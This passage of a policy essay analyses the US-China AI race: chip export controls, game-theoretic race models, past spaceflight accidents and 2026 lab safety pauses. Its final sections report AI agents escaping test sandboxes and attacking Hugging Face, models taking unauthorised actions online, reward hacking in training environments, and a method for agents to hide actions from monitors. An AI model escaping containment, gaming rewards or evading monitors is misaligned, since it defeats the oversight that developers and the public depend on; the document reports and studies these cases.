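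Signs of disruption appeared within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next generation of its model could take longer, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's Eddie Wu said the company might reduce its long-term data-centre target. The Straits Times also reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Executives have some reason to exaggerate the damage if they want the rule relaxed, but admitting it on an earnings call could also alarm investors.

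The rule may also speed up American companies. They have had trouble building data centres fast enough at home, and could rent the foreign capacity that Chinese companies have to give up. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. Slowing China this way wouldn't necessarily slow AI development worldwide.

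Smuggling could weaken the rule. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced other chips through purchases by universities.

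In one American prosecution, an export officer who visited a South-East Asian warehouse allegedly found dummy servers labelled with stickers from the real ones, which had gone to China. The United States had only eight such officers worldwide in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. Even so, some data-centre owners may decide that smuggling their chips into China pays better than finding new customers.

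Beijing said the rule breached the two leaders' understandings and threatened to retaliate. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump had suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The prospect of later sales gives China a reason to stay on good terms with him. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing needs to stop controls from escalating, and that restricting rare earths again would destroy the truce.

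### Have the controls slowed China or spurred it on?

There is good evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese labs in the short term. The labs say they lack chips, and Chinese factories cannot make up the shortage. Epoch AI says Huawei may produce only about 1% as much AI computing power as Nvidia by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. David Feith, who favours strict controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2% as much as the whole United States in 2026. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and customers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

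Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system rivals one of Nvidia's best on some measures, but it costs $8 million and uses many scarce chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese production is improving but is still held back by the machines that print circuits and the supply of memory.

Those who argue that the controls spurred China on point to its efficient models and growing chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production accelerated while the controls were in force, and argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the methods Chinese labs have published. The Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026) likewise says that companies responded to the restrictions with their own innovations. These accounts are plausible,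 but American labs have also made their models much more efficient without such a shortage, and Beijing was already trying to build a chip industry before 2022.

It would help to know whether Chinese labs' efficiency improved faster than American labs' after the controls began, after allowing for what the Chinese labs learned through distillation. If both improved equally, scarcity probably wasn't the main cause. A lab can become more efficient and still fall behind because it has too few chips, so efficiency gains alone wouldn't show that the controls had backfired.

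The November rule offers a better test because it should hurt Chinese companies that rent many chips abroad more than those with their own data centres in China. Suppose the renters used to release a major model every five months and now take eight, while the companies with their own data centres go from five months to six. That extra month may reflect problems that affect everyone, so the rule would account for about two months of the renters' three-month delay. This would probably be an underestimate, because the renters would also compete for chips inside China and slow the other companies down. If the renters kept to their old schedule, either they had found other chips or the controls mattered less than their executives claimed.

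The effect of export controls on the chip industry has to be judged over a longer period. Suppose China would have 100 units of computing power without controls, growing by 50% a year. With controls it has only 60, but this grows by 70% a year because its own factories receive more money and customers. After about four years, China would have more computing power than it would have had without controls (60 × 1.7^t = 100 × 1.5^t, so t ≈ 4.1). The controls would therefore have set China back if transformative AI arrived before then, but helped it if transformative AI took ten years. There is no evidence yet that Chinese growth has risen by nearly this much, and advanced chipmaking machines may remain a bottleneck for longer than four years.

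I think the evidence for a near-term slowdown, which includes chip shortages, long queues and companies changing their plans, is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting boost, which depends mostly on guesses about what Chinese companies would have done otherwise. An adviser to the Chinese government quoted by The Straits Times admitted that the country's chips lagged behind but said the curbs gave it "a window period to grow ourselves". He may be right about the 2030s, but growth by then wouldn't help a lab that needs chips next spring.

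### What slows everyone

Some effects of rivalry slow both countries. Companies that fear being copied publish less, so researchers elsewhere repeat their work. If two labs each run 1,000 experiments and 600 are the same, they learn from 1,400 different experiments instead of 2,000. China is also spending heavily to reproduce chips and machines that already exist abroad. That makes sense as insurance, but the engineers doing this work aren't discovering anything new.

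More money does little to speed up AI development while the supply of chips is fixed. If every buyer's budget rises by 30% but factories can't produce more chips that year, prices rise and nobody trains a larger model. Higher prices eventually pay for new factories, so the extra money speeds up development only after a delay. Development also slows when companies pause over safety concerns, although rivalry pressures them to keep those pauses short.

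The rivalry also contributes to power shortages. If the United States and China trusted each other, some of the American chips waiting for a grid connection would probably already be running on China's spare electricity.

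## Why would a state in a race accept more danger?

A state in a race accepts more danger when taking fewer safety precautions raises its chance of winning by enough to outweigh the added risk of disaster. A state can make this choice without being reckless or ignorant. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this choice to find out what makes a race more dangerous.

### Safety as a handicap

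The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams (countries or companies) compete to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins and builds the AI.
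4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example of two people on thin ice, second place was worth 60 or 20 out of 100, which is an enmity of 0.4 or 0.8.

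The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Complete safety takes 1 point off a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, a strong team can easily lose that point and still win, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on who takes the fewest precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, since a lab can know its budget without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things change:

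- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it ε/n.

The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost. That gives se/μ = 1/n, or

s = μ ÷ (en)

If the result is 1 or more, the teams are completely safe. With μ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, s is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Each team has an average payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and its average payoff would be 0.5, but either could raise its own payoff by choosing less safety.

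### What the teams know about each other

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses

s = x ÷ (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams take more precautions because they will probably win anyway, and weak teams gamble.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Call it Δ (delta). If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s − Δ = s(1 − e), so the leader can afford a safety level of

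s = Δ ÷ e

again up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows it to reduce the risk to 40%.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall risk:

| What each team knows | Risk when μ is small | Risk when μ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ ÷ (en), if μ < en | 0 |
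| Its own capability | 1 − μn ÷ [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ ÷ [(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ ÷ [e(n + 1)], if μ < e | The same, plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ [e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
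| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team has no special reason to gamble if it doesn't know whether it is weak, or to undercut a rival on safety if it doesn't know they are level. Whether private or public information is worse depends on enmity and μ. When enmity is 0.5, a leader known by everyone to be more than 0.5 ahead can be completely safe without losing the race. Leads that large occur in a quarter of two-team races.

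Halving enmity helps in every case, so it matters a great deal how governments would feel about losing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which implies an enmity below 1. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" implies an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They could do so with far less enmity than the slogan implies, since an enmity of 0.5 already produces a 56% risk in the two-team example with private information.

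These percentages aren't forecasts for AI, because nobody knows how to measure μ or e. The comparisons between rows are more useful.

### Would India's entry make the race more dangerous?

India would make the race more dangerous if it entered as an equal. With an enmity of 1, adding a third equal team raises the risk from 50% to 67% when the teams have no information, and from 67% to 75% when they do. Each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness. When capabilities are public, a third equal team also shrinks the average gap between the top two teams from a third of μ to a quarter.

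But India is far behind. Suppose everyone knows that America's capability is 0.9, China's is 0.6 and India's is 0.1. With an enmity of 1, America's lead of 0.3 over China results in a 70% risk, whether or not India takes part. If India reached 0.8, America's lead over its nearest rival would shrink to 0.1 and the risk would rise to 90%.

The model assumes that the strongest team always wins, which implies that India would have no effect until it overtook China. That implication goes too far. If the third-place team could win by luck, India would start to matter somewhat earlier, though it would still matter little at its present distance from the frontier.

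A competitor that is far behind can still add danger. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes an earlier model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A country that is far behind and can't bear to lose may gamble because careful work gives it almost no chance of winning. India doesn't look like such a country, since it has good relations with the United States and seems mainly to want independence.

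More teams can even make a race safer if each knows only its own capability and μ is large. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, adding a third equal team lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.6%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat two opponents than one. If the same capabilities were public, the third team would raise the risk from 9.7% to 14%, because the top two teams would tend to be closer in capability.

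In most recent models, extra competitors add danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario in which the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario as an assumption, so the model produces only the changes from that figure.

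These are models of companies, so if America has three frontier labs and China has two, the race has five teams rather than two. Armstrong's formula with no information then gives a risk of 80%, assuming all five are equally capable and the enmity between them is 1. Two American labs presumably fear each other less than they fear China, although their investors may fear the rival lab at least as much. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce both the number of competitors and the enmity between them.

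The type of newcomer matters too. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a publicly funded project that put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more careful. India already spends public money on AI, but American and Chinese developers would have no reason to adjust to an Indian lab until it was much closer to the frontier, and getting there cautiously would be expensive.

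### How much does a small lead decide?

In Armstrong's model, a team that is ahead by a hair always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Two states compete, and each one's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety. The chance that state i beats state j is

exp(mkᵢ) ÷ [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)]

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 52% when m is 1, 62% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher performance becomes certain to win, and the model becomes the same as Armstrong's.

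Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that an advantage does more to raise a state's chance of winning. A state has little reason to give up precautions if doing so raises its chance from 50% to only 52%, but it has a strong reason if its chance rises to 88%. When states know nothing about capabilities, or each knows only its own, greater decisiveness always raises the risk unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, the risk mostly rises, but in Emery-Xu's simulations it falls slightly once m, the measure of decisiveness, exceeds about 20.

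Luck also changes how information affects danger. Learning a rival's capability can reveal a wide gap, in which case the leader relaxes and the laggard gives up, or a close contest, in which case both cut corners. In the paper's main example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous when m is below 6 and openness is more dangerous when m is above 6. For the same values in a perfectly decisive race, Armstrong's formulas give a danger of about 49% under both secrecy and openness, so the choice makes almost no difference.

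Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical examples of both effects. Sputnik showed that the contest was close, and the United States put more effort into its delayed satellite programme. Most countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. Secrecy let South Africa build a few nuclear weapons without starting a race, but during the Cold War it also helped create the false belief in a missile gap.

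The examples are suggestive but don't really test the model. Washington responded to the missile gap by building more missiles, which isn't the same as building them less safely. Many countries also have other reasons not to want nuclear weapons, such as an alliance with a country that has them.

The decisiveness of the AI race, meaning how much a lead improves the odds of winning, depends largely on whether recursive self-improvement would make a small lead permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would. In Gan's scenario, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level. Halving the decisiveness of that contest lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%.

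States' beliefs about decisiveness also affect the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more certain that a bomb would work, so they made the project larger and more secretive and became more willing to take risks. If decisiveness is low, exaggerated claims that AGI is certain and close could lead governments to take risks for little advantage.

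Publishing capabilities would probably help when progress is uncertain or one country is well ahead, and do harm when two countries are level in a decisive race. Published information can also help rivals in ways that these one-off models leave out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time, and finds that hiding capabilities makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

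### When does unsafe conduct spread?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds. A developer that ignores safety works faster and avoids the cost of precautions, but it risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. An inspector may also catch it in any round, and it then loses that round's sales. Developers tend to copy whoever is earning the most, rather than calculate the best strategy as they do in the other models.

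In a short race the final prize is worth far more than the sales made along the way. Suppose that two developers compete for a prize of 100, which they share if they finish together, and that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe developer can win 100 in two-thirds of the time, equivalent to 150 in the time that a safe race takes. Ignoring sales and the cost of precautions, their average earnings over that time are:

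| What the developers do | 20% risk of a setback | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| One is safe, the other unsafe | Safe 0, unsafe 120 | Safe 0, unsafe 60 | Safe 0, unsafe 15 |
| Both are unsafe | 60 each | 30 each | 7.5 each |

If unsafe developers face a 20% risk of losing everything, unsafe conduct spreads and the developers earn more than if they had all been safe. At 60%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and earn 30 instead of the 50 they would have earned if all had been safe. At 90%, they are in a trust dilemma, and safe conduct tends to spread because unsafe developers usually lose everything.

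The boundaries depend on the speed advantage, which Han and colleagues call s. Safety is better for the developers as a group if the risk is above 1 − 1/s, and it tends to spread without enforcement if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). For a speed advantage of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. A rule that enforces safety is useful between 33% and 78%, is unnecessary above 78%, and leaves the developers worse off below 33%.

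Rules are useful in a wider range of cases when there are more than two developers. A single careless developer can beat all the careful ones, so safe conduct no longer spreads by itself, even when the risk is high.

Inspections do little in a short race. With the paper's numbers, the prize is worth 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so the prize averages 100 per round while sales bring in only 4. Losing a round's sales hardly matters to a developer that may soon win the prize. To deter it, an inspector would need the power to slow it down or take away the prize.

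In a race that lasts many thousands of rounds, everyday sales and the risk of getting caught matter more. Suppose two developers share sales of 4 per round, precautions cost each of them 1, and unsafe conduct carries a 40% risk of losing everything. Each earns 1 per round if both are safe, and an average of 1.2 if both are unsafe and nobody inspects them.

Now suppose inspectors catch an unsafe developer 30% of the time. If each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, safe conduct will spread. But developers would earn slightly more if they were all unsafe (1.09 instead of 1), so by this measure the inspections do harm. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race.

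That conclusion doesn't apply well to dangerous AI, because the model counts only what developers earn. A 40% risk of failure may be worth taking for a company that can lose only its own money, but terrible for neighbours who would suffer from the accident. Han and colleagues find that their results for short races also hold if a disaster hurts the other racers. But harm to the public would still make safety more valuable and strengthen the case for regulation at lower levels of risk.

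Real people may also respond to risk less than the model suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a version of this race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, and the maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the group. The 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly in the planned comparison, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict what they did.

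Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when they had fallen behind or their opponent had just made one. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so other experiments need to confirm them. Unlike the players, governments have advisers and more than a few minutes to decide. If officials nevertheless behave like the players, telling them that AI is dangerous might do less to prevent unsafe moves than assuring them that they aren't losing.

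### What happens if the assumptions are wrong?

In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs. The results of the models above depend mostly on four assumptions: safety slows development, there is one winner, a disaster hurts everyone, and developers judge the risk correctly. Changing these one at a time shows how much the results depend on each. The table uses the simplest case, in which two teams know nothing about capabilities, μ and e are both 1, and the risk is 50%.

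| Assumption | Change | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs speed | Precautions cost a quarter less speed | 33% |
| Safety costs speed | Precautions cost no speed, or make the AI better | 0% |
| There is one winner, and only it can cause a disaster | Both teams' safety matters equally | 75% |
| A disaster hurts everyone | A rival's disaster leaves a team with half the value of winning | 33% |
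| Developers judge the risk correctly | Both underestimate it by a fifth | 75% |

**Safety work slows developers down.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a model for extra tests and may lose customers to a less careful competitor. But some safety work also makes a product better. Customers want an AI agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so competition can encourage developers to solve these problems.

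Customers reward only the safety they can see. They will notice an agent that makes mistakes every day, but not one that would deceive its developers once in a million tasks. So even if most safety work pays for itself, work to prevent rare disasters may still slow a developer down.

Better safety methods can also lead developers to speed up. In one of Gan's calculations, faster progress in safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. Because they race faster, the risk falls only to 66%.

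If the loser of the race also builds a powerful AI, it can cause a disaster too. Each team's precautions then protect it less, because the other team might still fail, so both take fewer. This raises the risk in the table to 75%. This case is probably more realistic for the United States and China than a race with one winner, since neither would stop when the other finished first.

Sharing the benefits has the opposite effect, because it lowers enmity. A country that expects to share them may even prefer to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes how a first-mover advantage can make firms release AI too early, though firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes all its discoveries about capabilities, so none can get ahead and the race disappears. Real labs publish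 late and keep some results to themselves, and governments would be even less likely to share everything with a rival.

**A disaster hurts everyone.** A state that stays out of the race would still suffer from a disaster its rival caused, so the prospect of one may do little to stop it from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point formally. The loss from a disaster appears on both sides when each player compares its options, so it cancels out.

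Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −1,000 to everyone. If China races alone, the risk of disaster is 30%, and America's expected value is −300. If America joins with an even chance of winning and the risk stays at 30%, its expected value is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −265. Racing is better for America than staying out, although both countries would prefer that nobody raced. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

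The cancellation is complete only if joining the race doesn't add to the danger. In this example, America should stay out if its entry would raise the risk above 33⅓%. A government will see little reason to hold back if it thinks disaster is coming anyway, but it has a strong reason to do so if it thinks its own choice affects the risk.

If a disaster would mostly hurt the country that caused it, both countries would be more careful, because losing the race would be less frightening. The winner might fail and leave the other with a second chance. Countries may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies would mind more, since they tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. But evidence about military casualties may be a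 poor guide to AI, since an AI disaster could threaten an autocrat's own life and power.

The model assumes that developers judge the risk correctly. If both teams instead think the risk is a fifth lower than it is, precautions seem less valuable and they take fewer. They accept what they believe is a 60% risk, when the true risk is 75%. If they overestimated the risk by a quarter, the true risk would fall to 30%.

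The more optimistic team is also more likely to win. Suppose that one team's choices carry a 75% risk and the other's carry 50%. The careless team wins 72% of the time, so the overall risk is 68%, higher than the 62.5% average of the two. Careful developers do little to reduce the overall risk if they usually lose.

Nobody knows the true risk, and researchers start from very different assumptions about it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that a country that races has an 85% chance of developing AI safely, while in Gan's main scenario, racing labs have only a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Officials may be inclined to believe whichever figure lets them keep racing.

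States can also misjudge the lead. When capabilities are public, a leader that is 0.4 ahead of a bitter enemy can maintain a safety level of 40%. If its intelligence service wrongly reports a lead of 0.1, the leader will cut safety to 10%, and the risk of disaster will rise from 60% to 90% even though its rival has done nothing. American suspicions that benchmarks understate Chinese models' capabilities could have this effect, even if the benchmarks are accurate.

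## What has competition done to safety in practice?

Competition has sometimes led engineers to take risks that a slower programme might have avoided. The best-known evidence from spaceflight and missile development is three fatal accidents, each caused only partly by haste. The evidence from AI is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, but by the end of September both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training over safety concerns. Neither company named China as the rival when it explained these decisions.

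### Three accidents

On 24 October 1960 a Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad and killed at least 74 people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's missile forces. The day before, a fault had let corrosive fuel past the missile's seals, so engineers had about two days to launch it or drain it and send it for overhaul. They chose to repair it while it was still fueled. Somebody then reset a timing device while the batteries were connected, and the second-stage engine fired into the tanks below. The official inquiry blamed a flaw in the control system and managers who were too confident in the missile. According to later memoirs, Moscow also wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November.

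Three American astronauts died on 27 January 1967 when fire swept through their Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal on the ground. The review board suspected the wiring but never found the exact source of the spark. It blamed the pure oxygen in the sealed cabin, the flammable materials around the crew, and a hatch that took at least 90 seconds to open. In a sign of haste, the test team had received 209 pages of revised procedures only the evening before, but the board decided that the revisions hadn't contributed to the accident. NASA had used pure oxygen on the earlier Mercury and Gemini flights without a fatal fire, so that choice predated the rush to the Moon.

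Soyuz 1 is the strongest case for blaming haste. All three uncrewed tests of the new spacecraft had gone badly wrong before Vladimir Komarov took off in it on 23 April 1967. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the United States had launched ten crews, and Soviet leaders wanted a success in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. On the way down, Komarov's main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve tangled, and he was killed. A less hurried programme would have waited for a clean test flight. But the parachute had opened on the previous flight, so one more test might have missed the fault.

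The R-16 flew about three months after the explosion, with a modified control system, and the Soviet government hid the disaster until 1989. After the 1967 accidents, NASA flew no crews for 20 months and the Soviet Union flew none for 18. NASA fitted a hatch that opened in seconds, removed flammable materials and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad. Soviet engineers redesigned the parachute container and flew several uncrewed missions before launching another cosmonaut. Neither country fell far behind, because both had stopped, though not by agreement. The race soon encouraged risk-taking again. In December 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of its largest rocket, partly because of intelligence that a Soviet crew might get there first.

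It's hard to say how many lives a slower race would have saved, because the successful flights had deadlines too. An organisation can also put itself under pressure without a foreign rival. After NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission criticised the pressure to keep up an ambitious flight schedule, which NASA had set itself long after winning the race to the Moon.

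### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises delays in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

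- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

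Neither promise covers a close race against even one careless competitor, which is where a promise to pause would matter most. The condition about competitors is also hard to meet. If Anthropic had four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of making a strong argument, all four would do so only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). One careless Chinese lab could release Anthropic from this promise even if every American lab behaved well. Anthropic's July 2026 version still had an appendix of commitments about competitors.

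The new policy resembles the race models, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. But competition wasn't the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Some safeguards it might need later, such as security against the most capable state-backed hackers, were probably impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic also complained that governments now put competitiveness and growth ahead of AI safety.

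An executive told Time, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The executive didn't name the competitors in the quoted remark. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it feared, pausing while careless developers moved ahead, had not yet arisen. The change is therefore good evidence of the effects Anthropic expected competition to have, but weaker evidence that competition had already had them.

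### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. A few days later AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online in one of its tests.

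Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. It cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, so the pause was partly a precaution.

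Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with some hacking evaluations. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents probe its own defences, and they found unknown software flaws that let them escape from sandboxes and reach the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved a public release of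 GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

| Decision in 2026 | Main reason the company gave | Rival named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause, February | Other developers might not pause | "Competitors", with no country given |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments, April | Faults were outpacing its checks | None |
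| Anthropic pauses riskier training, summer | Incidents during hacking tests | None |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | None |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | A model gained unauthorised internet access | None |

The nearest rival was American in each case. Nolan (2026), who reported the summer pause for Fortune, called OpenAI Anthropic's "bitter rival" in the AI race. Anthropic does name a foreign rival, the Chinese Communist Party, in *2028*, which asks the US government for tighter chip controls.

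These pauses suggest that companies can show restraint despite competition, but they were short and partial. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, compared with an American lead over China of six to nine months. OpenAI also lost little ground in August to Anthropic, which paused some of its own training at about the same time, much as the American and Soviet space programmes both stopped in 1967. A six-month pause by one company alone would be a harder test of restraint.

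The new precautions also take computing power to run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a lab with a fixed supply of chips monitored everything, it would have about a sixth less computing power for the work itself (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). A company that skipped the monitoring could run more experiments.

The best evidence that haste caused harm comes from Anthropic's account of its training. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Some environments rewarded models for cheating, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. During the April freeze, Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

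Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat, to find out what such faults could do. That model tried to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack simulated companies, while Anthropic's production models did not behave nearly as badly in the same scenarios. Anthropic therefore suspects that faulty environments were one of the causes of the real incidents. But Anthropic doesn't say that competition made it work so fast, and a company without close rivals might also want better models quickly.

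Anthropic took some precautions before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to exploit its rewards. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. However, these accounts come from Anthropic itself. At OpenAI, outsiders have found problems that the company's own checks had missed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, discovered a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

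### Does China have guardrails?

China has many AI rules, contrary to Trump's claim that it has no guardrails, but they do less about the most extreme dangers than one might expect from how many there are. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The US federal government has no comparable test that every public chatbot must pass.

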